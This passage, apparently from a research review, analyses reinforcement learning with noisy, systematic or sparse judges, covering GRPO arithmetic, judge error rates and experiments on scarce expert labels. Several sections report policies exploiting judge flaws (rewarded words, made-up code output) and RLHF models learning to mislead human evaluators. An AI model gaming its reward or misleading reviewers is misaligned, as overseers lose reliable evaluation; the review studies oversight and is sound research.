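Even when most rewarded answers are wrong, the average update favours right answers, because J is 0.8 in every row and a right answer is still nine times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. But the random part of the update grows relative to that average as right answers become rarer. The last column extends the 1/J² rule to cases where right and wrong answers aren't equally common. The number of verdicts is q(1 − q) / (J²s(1 − s)), where q is the share of all answers that the judge rewards. Both rules assume that a typical wrong answer moves the model's parameters about as much as a typical right one. This increase is on top of the extra attempts that rare success requires even with a perfect judge.

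False positives cause nearly all of this harm. If the judge rejected 10% of right answers but never accepted a wrong one, every rewarded answer would be right, and the last column would be 1.2 at a 50% success rate and about 1.1 at the three lower rates. At a 0.1% success rate, a judge that rejects 10% of right answers must accept no more than about one wrong answer in 1,100 for at least half of the rewarded answers to be right.

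The judge may also make more mistakes on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% on the easiest. That would roughly halve the few rewards for correct answers on the hardest problems.

### Groups in which every answer fails

A correctly judged group in which every answer fails teaches GRPO nothing, because equal rewards leave every advantage at zero. With N answers per group, the chance that a correctly judged group contains both right and wrong answers is

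1 − sᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ

At a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them. At 0.1%, the share is about 98%. Some versions of the algorithm discard these groups, but at the 0.1% rate a perfect judge would still have to score about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to find one group worth keeping.

Noise makes these groups harder to recognize. With the 10% error rates above and a 0.1% success rate, about 82% of groups receive mixed rewards, but 98% of those contain no right answer. On the groups with no right answer, a perfect judge would leave the policy unchanged, but the noisy judge reinforces whichever wrong answers it accepted. Discarding groups with equal rewards no longer filters them out, because their rewards differ.

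If the policy never succeeds, J has no effect on training, since there are no right answers to reward. If false positives are random, each answer then has a 10% chance of being rewarded. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards helped a model whose existing habits were good. On a task the model always fails, its habits lead to wrong answers, and random rewards may strengthen them.

### How long learning takes to start

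Rad and colleagues' equation for the success rate s, ds/dt = η(J/σ)[s(1 − s)]², predicts that learning is fastest when the policy succeeds half the time. With a perfect judge, it predicts that the success rate rises about 127 times more slowly at 1% than at 50%.

When s is small, 1 − s is close to 1, and the result depends on whether the judge accepts any wrong answers. If it accepts none, it rewards a share Js of all answers, so σ is about √(Js). Starting from a success rate s₀, this gives

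ds/dt ≈ η√J × s^(3/2), so takeoff time ≈ 2 / (η√J × √s₀)

If the judge has a false positive rate f, and s is much smaller than f, the false positives fix σ at about √(f(1 − f)). Then

ds/dt ≈ ηJs² / √(f(1 − f)), so takeoff time ≈ √(f(1 − f)) / (ηJs₀)

If the initial success rate is 100 times lower, training therefore takes 10 times as long without false positives and 100 times as long with them. The table shows the time needed to reach a 50% success rate, calculated from the full equation in units of 1/η.

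| Starting success rate | Perfect judge | Judge with 10% errors of each kind | Slowdown from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.3 | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 20 | 46 | 2.3 times |
| 0.01% | 200 | 3,800 | 19 times |

The simplified formulas give 20 and 200 for the perfect judge and about 38 and 3,750 for the noisy one. The full equation is also approximate, because it treats each question separately, assumes small updates and constant error rates, and ignores sampling noise by assuming very large groups.

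The assumed group size matters a great deal. At a 0.01% success rate, GRPO would give a right answer an advantage of about 100 in a very large group, but at most √15, or about 3.9, in a group of 16. If the same equation uses the average advantages for groups of 16, takeoff from 0.01% takes about 2,600 units with a perfect judge and 4,400 with the noisy one. Learning is very slow in both cases, and noise adds about 70% to the time instead of multiplying it by 19.

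When groups are small, noise probably does more harm by moving the policy at random than by slowing its average progress. Rad and colleagues compare the effect of small groups to genetic drift, in which chance changes how common a gene is. The policy fluctuates around its average path, and the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. A rare correct method could therefore become even rarer by chance before it is rewarded often enough to spread.

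### Why the success rate can stay at zero

In Rad and colleagues' equation, training can't raise a success rate of zero, because the policy never writes a right answer for the judge to reward.

A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so "zero" here means too rare to turn up during training. If the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, a run with 600,000 answers has a 0.06% chance of containing a success.

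A model may also learn to solve one question by training on others. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, gave half of the training questions wrong labels. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answers improved about as fast on those questions as on correctly labelled ones, though it later fell behind. The researchers attribute the early improvement to the parameters that all questions share. Training on other questions can raise a question's success rate above zero only if the model succeeds on some related ones.

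### Labels that the model cannot match

Yang and colleagues argue that a label affects training only if the model sometimes produces the matching answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions with two kinds of wrong label. Some were text the model was unlikely to write, and others were wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 24.8.

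| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model was unlikely to produce | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of the labels were text the model was unlikely to write, only 80 questions had usable labels, yet the model gained 11 points, as much as with 400 usable labels. This is encouraging for sparse oversight, because the unusable labels acted much like missing ones. But part of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly, and the model gained nearly 20 points with 720 correct labels. When 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, training made the model worse.

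A correct label also has no effect if the model never produces the matching answer. Yang and colleagues exclude such questions from their study because the model would need outside knowledge to learn from them. An expert's correct answer to a hard question may therefore have no effect, but a wrong answer can do damage if the model tends to make the same mistake.

Their method for repairing labels is also unlikely to help when success is rare. It replaces a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has grown steadily more frequent. Across the range of noise rates, this raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.6 to 3.9 points. But when 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, the model trained with this method scored only 25.1, about where it started. If the right answer is rare, the most common answer is wrong, and the method could replace a correct label with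 an incorrect one.

### Losing rare right answers

Training can lose a rare right method even on a question that the model often answers correctly. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing that method. If the policy succeeds with probability s and uses the rare method with probability r, the chance is

(1 − r)ᴺ − (s − r)ᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ

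When a group contains right answers but none that use the rare correct method, training makes those answers more likely. Since probabilities add up to one, the rare method tends to become less likely.

The second column of the table applies the formula to a question with a 50% success rate and a method that appears in 1% of answers. The other columns show how Qwen2.5-7B scored on six mathematics tests after training with each group size.

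| Answers per group | Chance of an update without the rare method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Very small groups often produce no update, and large groups are more likely to include the rare method. Groups of eight do worst in both the calculation and the pass@256 results, where they left the model below the 70.5 it scored before training.

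F-GRPO shrinks updates from questions the model already answers well. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share of right answers)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. In a group of eight, that setting keeps 94% of the update if one answer is right but only 35% if seven are. With groups of eight, pass@256 rose from 64.1 to 70.3 and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6.

Plyusov and colleagues derived and tested F-GRPO for settings where rewards are correct. With a noisy judge, it could do harm on hard tasks, where a single rewarded answer in a group is usually a false positive. F-GRPO would keep nearly all of the misleading update from that answer while shrinking the more reliable updates from easier questions.

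### Where the noise experiments started

The main noise studies began with models that could already do much of what the researchers tested. The models' scores don't all measure the same thing, and the last column of the table shows how they differ.

| Study | Model and task | Starting level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 4.8% | Correct answers inside a box tag |
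| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | 48.7% | Average share of unit tests passed, minus format penalties |
| Plesner and colleagues | GLM4 9B, MBPP | 60.9% | Average share of unit tests passed, minus format penalties |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, GPQA Diamond | 54.0% | Correct answers to multiple-choice science questions |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python problems | 12.8% | Problems solved on the first attempt |
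| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models, three subjects | 6% to 94% on each training question | Questions solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts |

Much of Lv and colleagues' low starting score of 5% probably reflects how the model presented its answers, so it is a weaker exception than it looks. The scoring program read only the text inside the box tag and missed right answers elsewhere. Rewarding common reasoning phrases, without checking any answers during training, raised the same model's score to 70%, which would be hard to explain if the model had lacked the mathematical ability. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues don't separate the effect of presentation from that of mathematical ability,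 so we don't know exactly how much of the low score was due to presentation.

Their result still shows that training can work even when very few of the rewarded answers are right. If the model did about as well on the training questions as on MATH-500, only about 7% of the answers rewarded at the start were right when the researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of questions. The model improved anyway. It could combine evidence about one shared habit, such as putting the answer in the box, from thousands of questions. Finding a different rare solution to each question would be harder.

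The GPQA experiment provides little evidence about hard tasks. The model's best score was 60.0% with correct rewards and 60.3% when the researchers inverted the rewards in 30% of groups. But training with correct rewards added only six points on 198 questions, so there was little improvement for noise to reduce.

Rahman and colleagues' filter removes most questions that the model rarely solves, although a question with a true success rate of 1% still has about a 15% chance of passing. Rad and colleagues' average of 12.8% may also include problems that their model never solved. But none of these studies tests a partly unreliable judge on a task where the model's overall success rate is below 1%. The success rate on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles started below 1%, but reliable tests scored every program.

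### Raising the success rate

Optimists can reply that developers don't have to start with the full task. A curriculum starts with easier problems and gradually makes them harder. Hints put part of the solution in the prompt, and partial credit rewards progress before the model can finish the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) cites theoretical work on how curricula, hints, and choosing questions according to the model's current performance make learning more efficient.

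These methods also make noise easier to tolerate, because more of what the judge scores is correct. Suppose a task has five steps and the policy gets each one right 25% of the time, independently, so it completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts. If the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, fewer than 1% of the complete answers it accepts are right. If it scores each step separately with the same error rates, 75% of the steps it accepts are right. Scoring steps takes five judgments per attempt instead of one, but each judgment is much more useful.

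Partial credit got learning started on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. Wu and colleagues also relied on it, because their model almost never got the random calculations exactly right. They attribute the model's improvement to its existing skill at single arithmetic steps.

*Milestones over Outcome* (2026) compared rewards for intermediate goals with rewards for the final answer alone on geometry problems. A seven-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers reached 79.1% of the intermediate goals, but it reached every goal in a problem 5.9% of the time. Rewarding it for the share of goals it reached raised that figure to 15.2%.

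These methods work best when a program can check the steps. For research plans, experts might have to write the hints, design easier versions of the task and decide what counts as progress. They would judge fewer complete plans but spend more time preparing the training.

Experts could also check only the answers that a cheap judge accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and it screens 1,000 answers at a 0.1% success rate. It accepts about 101, of which about one is right. If experts with the same error rates check those answers and then recheck the ones they accept, fewer than two remain on average, and about 42% of the final acceptances are right. This takes about 112 expert judgments, instead of the 1,000 needed for experts to check every answer once. But the calculation assumes that the checks make independent errors, and an answer that misleads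 the cheap judge may mislead the experts too.

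## Whether mistakes in judging hard work are random

In the experiments where training tolerated wrong rewards on 30% or 40% of questions, the errors were random. Mistakes made by experts, and by the proxies that stand in for them, have causes, and whatever misleads a judge about one answer will probably mislead the same judge about similar answers.

### Image labels and human raters

An older form of this dispute concerns image classifiers. In the fictional dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a pessimist named Doomimir argues that people who rate an AI system's actions will make mistakes, and that training will teach the system to please the raters. Simplicia, the optimist, replies that networks can learn to read handwritten digits from mostly random labels, and asks why biased human ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance. Doomimir never answers her, but a comment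 on the dialogue offers a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the errors too.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found the effect that Simplicia relies on. Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, their best network classified 91% of digits correctly. They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, and accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a similar result for noise that makes every wrong label equally likely. With enough data, certain networks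 approach the best possible accuracy as long as the fraction of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, which is 90% for ten digits.

In both cases, the errors had nothing to do with how a particular image looked. Suppose instead that raters label every seven with a bar through its stem as a four, and make no other mistakes. Only 4% of images are mislabeled, and most sevens still have the right label. But a network that can detect the bar will learn to label barred sevens as fours, and more data from the same raters will only reinforce the mistake. Training therefore tolerates label noise only if the right label is the most common one within every group of images that the network can tell apart.

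Rolnick and colleagues' results also give a developer with too few correct labels little reason to rely on noise tolerance. Removing correct labels reduced their network's accuracy more than adding wrong ones did. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

### Errors that a policy can learn

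Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors in reward training. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where a program can check every answer. They then deliberately built mistakes into the judge. Each full run had 500 updates of 256 answers, always to new questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions the models answered correctly on the first attempt after training.

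| The judge's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |
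| (Model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the judge rejected half of its right answers. The two errors tied to particular words had very different effects because the models changed more than the word itself. The polite word came with ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, but with the programming word the models began to write something like code and made up the output because they couldn't run it.

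This can happen even when a judge's initial J is high. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer but also every wrong answer containing a certain word. If the word appears in 5% of both right and wrong answers, the false positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, close to perfect. But answers with the word are always rewarded, while answers without it are rewarded only 20% of the time, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the false positive rate is 100% and J is zero. All rewards are then equal, so the policy stops learning.

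How much ability the policy has by then depends on which answers the word comes with. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect judge would give to answers containing the word or phrase. They tested about 60 short phrases, one per training run. Common phrases tended to stall training if their conditional advantage was positive and to destroy the model's ability if it was negative. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually did no harm, because the policy stopped using them as it learned to answer correctly. For example, two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14. The first appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and accuracy fell to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and accuracy rose to 89%.

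A judge that makes fewer errors can still produce worse models. A judge that accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it, accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides. But the models trained with the one-sided judge did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The main results were similar with three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the experiments used simple arithmetic and errors that the researchers designed, so they show what systematic errors can do but do not measure how often real judges make them.

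### Consulting a trusted judge some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested sparse oversight by having an error-free judge score every tenth update and the flawed judge score the rest. This mostly solved the problem when the flaw had only stalled training, as the model kept improving, though more slowly. Flaws that had destroyed the model's ability still did so, slightly later, unless the error-free judge scored every second update.

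In most cases, the policy kept exploiting the flaw even with the trusted judge's help. It learned to combine the rewarded feature with correct reasoning, so the flawed judge accepted nearly everything and almost all of the useful signal came from the trusted judge. The earlier calculation, in which a cheap judge with a J of 0.5 cut the number of expert verdicts needed from 1,000 to about 39, assumed random errors. If the policy learns to trigger the cheap judge's errors, J falls towards zero and most of that reduction disappears.

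Using the trusted judge for a tenth of the updates also takes a lot of work. In a run of 500 updates, the judge would score 12,800 answers if used for one update in ten and 64,000 if used for one in two. If each answer took an hour, an expert working full time would need more than six years for the first schedule and 32 years for the second.

### Harder problems and more convincing mistakes

Language models used as judges make mistakes that depend on the problem and on which model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same models then judged the answers without a key, much as an expert has to judge a research plan.

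The judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems. GPT-4o rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they often rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own solution.

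Judges also accepted more wrong answers from stronger models. On the same set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if the judge had accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its J would have been only 0.17. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it.

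Using a more capable judge helped least on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, which gives a J of 0.3. On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, it fell below 0.5, so J was negative, and rewards from such a judge would probably make a policy worse.

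A judge can do worse than a coin flip if it compares answers with its own wrong solution. Suppose a question has three options and the judge picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer and accepts every answer that matches its mistake. If the wrong answers divide evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them, and J is −0.5.

These judges were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably do better on the same problems, but the pattern could return on problems that are hard for the newer models. Two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also accepted more mistakes from stronger models, though the increase was smaller. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than tracking one policy as it improved. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured whether judges miss more exploitable errors as reward training proceeds.

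### Mistakes that experts share

Training on people's judgments can make those judgments less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes tests of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. On programming tasks, human approval increased by 14.3 points while correctness barely improved, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Models trained with a more accurate reward misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused much of the problem.

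*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this problem will be severe in AI safety research. Much of that research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which "human judgement is systematically flawed". One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a more capable one. The researchers compare such errors to the belief, widely held among nineteenth-century physicists, that a substance called the aether carried light waves. Polling more of those physicists would not have exposed the mistake, because they shared it. Experiments eventually exposed it, but the paper argues that safety research can't rely on such corrections, since developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

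The paper also argues that training concentrates a model's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of one kind of mistake and 20% of another, and the model makes both kinds equally often. The reviewers accept 10% of the first kind and 80% of the second, or 45% overall. Training discourages the first kind much more strongly. If only the second kind remains, the reviewers accept 80% of mistakes, even though they are as careful as before.

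Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The earlier formula for correlated verdicts gives a correlation of about 0.44 for that panel. According to the paper on automated alignment, the errors of automated researchers that share training data and parameters will probably overlap in a similar way, and human reviewers also share biases.

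The paper supports this case with reasoning and historical examples, but doesn't measure how often experts make the same mistake on such tasks. It also acknowledges that people judge some tasks without clear criteria quite well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus or whether a text is well written. Its argument therefore applies to hard tasks on which experts share a blind spot, which may be only some of the tasks that need expert judgment.

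### Evidence from other training runs

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Whether training slows, stalls or collapses depends mostly on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors, and the error rate determines how badly training suffers in each case.

Some of the results they cite are hard to explain with random errors. In one comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If those figures describe an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy gives a J of 0.62. Rad and colleagues' policy improved under random errors even at a J of 0.3, so the judges' errors probably had a pattern that made them more harmful than random ones. Such a pattern could also explain why Plesner and colleagues'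 small judge did far more damage than their random inversions.

The survey also covers work closer to what experts do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models on medical questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited items that the answers didn't satisfy grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But judges that compared answers without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric left out things that mattered. A more accurate judge can't correct that kind of error, because it would still be applying the same rubric.

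The evidence is narrow, as Gupta and Joshi acknowledge. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The survey found no training studies on long tasks in which a model acts on its own with software tools. The errors in Zhu and Kang's database queries are closer to those in expert work because people made them, but none of these studies measures the errors that careful experts make when they have enough time.

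### Systematic errors that do limited harm

Optimists can reply that a systematic error is dangerous only if the policy can exploit it to earn reward, and many such errors can't be exploited. A judge that wrongly rejects certain right answers usually just slows training. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues used a judge that rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. Experts who are too strict about style or notation may therefore do little lasting damage. The exception is a judge that rejects every answer in some area, because the policy then gets no reward there to learn from.

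A judge that accepts wrong answers can be harmless if the policy doesn't learn to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which programming tests missed some faulty programs. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the policy didn't increasingly exploit the gaps over 800 updates.

Inconsistent errors are also less dangerous. When Egashira and colleagues' judge accepted answers with the programming word only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with a perfect judge. When the judge accepted them 80% of the time, the error delayed training considerably but no longer destroyed the model's ability. This suggests that adding a second expert with different blind spots could help, because if each expert judges a random half of the outputs, each blind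 spot affects only half of the relevant verdicts.

That protection may be weaker on hard tasks. In the arithmetic experiment, a policy could eventually earn a reward on about 90% of its answers by getting them right, so an error that was rewarded half the time was a worse option. If a policy succeeds on only 1% of its attempts at a hard task, a type of wrong answer that the judge accepts 10% of the time earns ten times as much reward as trying to solve the task.

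Experts can also help fix a cheap judge instead of scoring enough updates to outweigh its errors. If a policy exploits a flaw in the judge in 10% of its outputs, 30 random spot-checks have a 96% chance of including at least one example. An expert who reads an answer with invented results would see the problem at once, and the developer could then correct the judge. This takes far less work than scoring every second update, but it works only if the expert recognizes the error.

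If the expert makes the same mistake, having few expert checks gives some protection at first. Suppose 2% of a policy's research plans have a flaw that the expert consistently misses. In 500 spot-checks, the expert would approve about ten flawed plans, which may be too few to make such plans much more common. But a proxy trained on those 500 verdicts could learn to reward the flaw across hundreds of thousands of outputs. When the same expert then spot-checks the proxy, the two will agree, and J will look better than it is.

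## What scarce expert labels have achieved in direct tests

A proxy can learn an expert's standards from a sample of judgments and then apply them to far more outputs than the expert could read. Several experiments have measured how many judgments this takes or limited the use of trusted judgments in other ways. In the reward-training experiments, a stronger model, an answer key or a proof checker stood in for the human expert.

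### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton ran the closest test of sparse expert oversight. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan the first experiment for proposed AI safety projects. Larger Claude models served as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each output and then scoring it out of 100.

Training directly on about 100,000 expert scores raised the scores experts gave by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the most that training can achieve, and they rate cheaper methods by the share of these gains each one recovers.

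The simplest proxy was the policy's starting model, given the expert's grading instructions. Training on its scores recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. Within a few hundred updates, the policy began to raise the proxy's scores in ways that lowered the expert's, which researchers call over-optimization. Even this baseline needed the expert to score outputs every 50 to 100 updates to show when to stop training.

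To recover more of the gain, Ye and Benton repeated a loop:

1. The expert critiques a sample of the policy's current outputs.
2. The researchers update the proxy to match those critiques.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores.
4. Training stops after a set number of updates, or once spot-checks show the expert's scores falling. The loop then starts again with the policy's new outputs.

One way to update the proxy was to rewrite its instructions. The expert model compared its own critiques of ten outputs with the proxy's and wrote a scoring guide. This method used about 3,000 expert judgments in total, mostly to choose among guides and watch for over-optimization. It recovered 35% of the gain for stories and about the same share for plans, where it did no better than the simplest proxy.

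Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores worked much better.

| Task | Judgments for the first proxy | Judgments added per round | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, full recovery took about a third as many judgments as direct training, and 80% recovery took as little as a twentieth. For plans, full recovery took about a tenth. But even the smallest setting began with 3,000 judgments. If each took an hour, an expert would work for a year and a half before the policy's training could start. Starting with far fewer could make the proxy worse. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story proxy on a small number of samples, its scores agreed less with the expert's than before,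 and they needed a larger set and several passes through it to reverse this.

The written critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained one proxy to predict the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as in the largest story setting, and the policy over-optimized against it within 200 updates in every round. Another proxy, trained on the critiques without the scores and with as many samples as in the smallest setting, recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as a proxy trained on both. Part of the difference may be because the proxies trained on critiques wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the scores-only proxy produced a number directly.

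These savings therefore came from detailed feedback, not from a tolerance for wrong rewards. They arose mostly because the proxy applied the expert's standards to outputs the expert never read, which it could do because it had already learned a good deal about stories and experiments.

Collecting fresh critiques during training also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted story training from the original model, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain. The first-round proxy, which had learned only from the starting model's stories, did not.

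Ye and Benton's results weaken the proposal that an expert need only check that a cheap judge's J is positive. For scores out of 100, the closest equivalent of J is the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's. In some later rounds, this correlation was positive but the expert's scores still fell as training went on. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong answers, can outweigh gradual improvements. Measuring the correlation cleanly also took on the order of 1,000 expert-scored samples.

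They studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. A language model's critiques may also be easier for another model to imitate than a person's. The expert's scores did have some random error, typically varying by 4 or 5 points for the same story.

### Updating the proxy with every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, needed fewer labels because they kept updating the reward model during training. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on choices between two responses to the same prompt. The standard method collects all the choices on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model to them and only then trains the policy. Asghari and colleagues instead updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. They also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to decide which responses to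 compare.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched the standard one with 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they project a thousandfold saving at a million choices. The proxy mattered here too, because the policy performed much worse when they trained it directly on the choices, without a reward model.

The choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It chose at random, weighted by its estimated preferences, so if it gave one response a 70% chance of being preferred, it still picked the other 30% of the time. The method therefore coped with many inconsistent choices, but the errors were random.

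### Labels for a fifth of the questions

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with each model generating eight answers per problem. They used the correct answers to only 20% of the problems. For the rest, they used the most common of the model's eight answers as the label.

Early in training, rewards based on such majority labels can be mostly right even when most of the labels are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority label and so correctly got no reward. Later, the policy tends to converge on its own mistakes. In another run they cite, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates while the reward kept rising. *Collective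 Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that this collapse gets worse with more training problems, and traces it to a direction of change that the updates from different problems share.

Wang and colleagues looked for the questions on which a correct label would change training most. They measured this with

gap = √(sum of (A − Ã)²)

where A is each answer's advantage under the correct label and Ã its advantage under the majority label. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. If the other three are correct, the true label reverses every advantage and the gap is √32, or 5.7, the largest possible. If all eight are wrong, the true label sets every advantage to zero, and the gap is √8, or 2.8. If the majority is right, the gap is zero. An expert's label therefore changes most when the policy can already find the right answer but a wrong one outvotes it.

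Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers during the run. One predicted whether a majority label was right, and the other predicted the gap. For three of the four models, they kept the 25% of majority labels that seemed most reliable, obtained correct labels for the 20% of questions with the largest predicted gaps, and discarded the remaining 55%. For the smallest model, they kept 10% of the majority labels.

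The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Majority labels only | Random 20% correct, rest majority | Targeted 20% correct | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

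The targeted labels prevented collapse and recovered at least 85% of the gain from a full answer key. Random labels added almost nothing to majority voting, and training still collapsed.

Labels for randomly chosen questions were still useful. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the random 20%, the models did consistently better than when the other questions were included with majority labels. Wrong majority labels had undone much of the benefit. Discarding doubtful labels also explains part of the targeted method's success. When the researchers used the full answer key to pick the questions with the largest true gaps, but kept majority labels for all the others, Qwen3-8B scored 39.5. That was four points below the targeted method, which had to predict the gaps but could discard questions.

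Covering a fifth of the problems takes about 3,500 labels per pass through the data, and each label was used to score eight answers. Research plans have no answer key, so an expert might have to read all 28,000 attempts.

### When choosing what to label helps

Ye and Benton also tried to choose informative samples. From a pool of about 100 outputs, they picked either those on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most or those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither method improved a prompted proxy's agreement with the expert more than random selection did.

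The difference probably comes from how the two experiments used labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each correct label replaced a wrong reward, so the choice of questions to label determined which errors stayed in the training data. Ye and Benton used five or ten critiques to write general instructions, and almost any handful of stories may reveal the same standards. Quality varied more between two sets of instructions based on the same critiques than between the averages for different selection methods.

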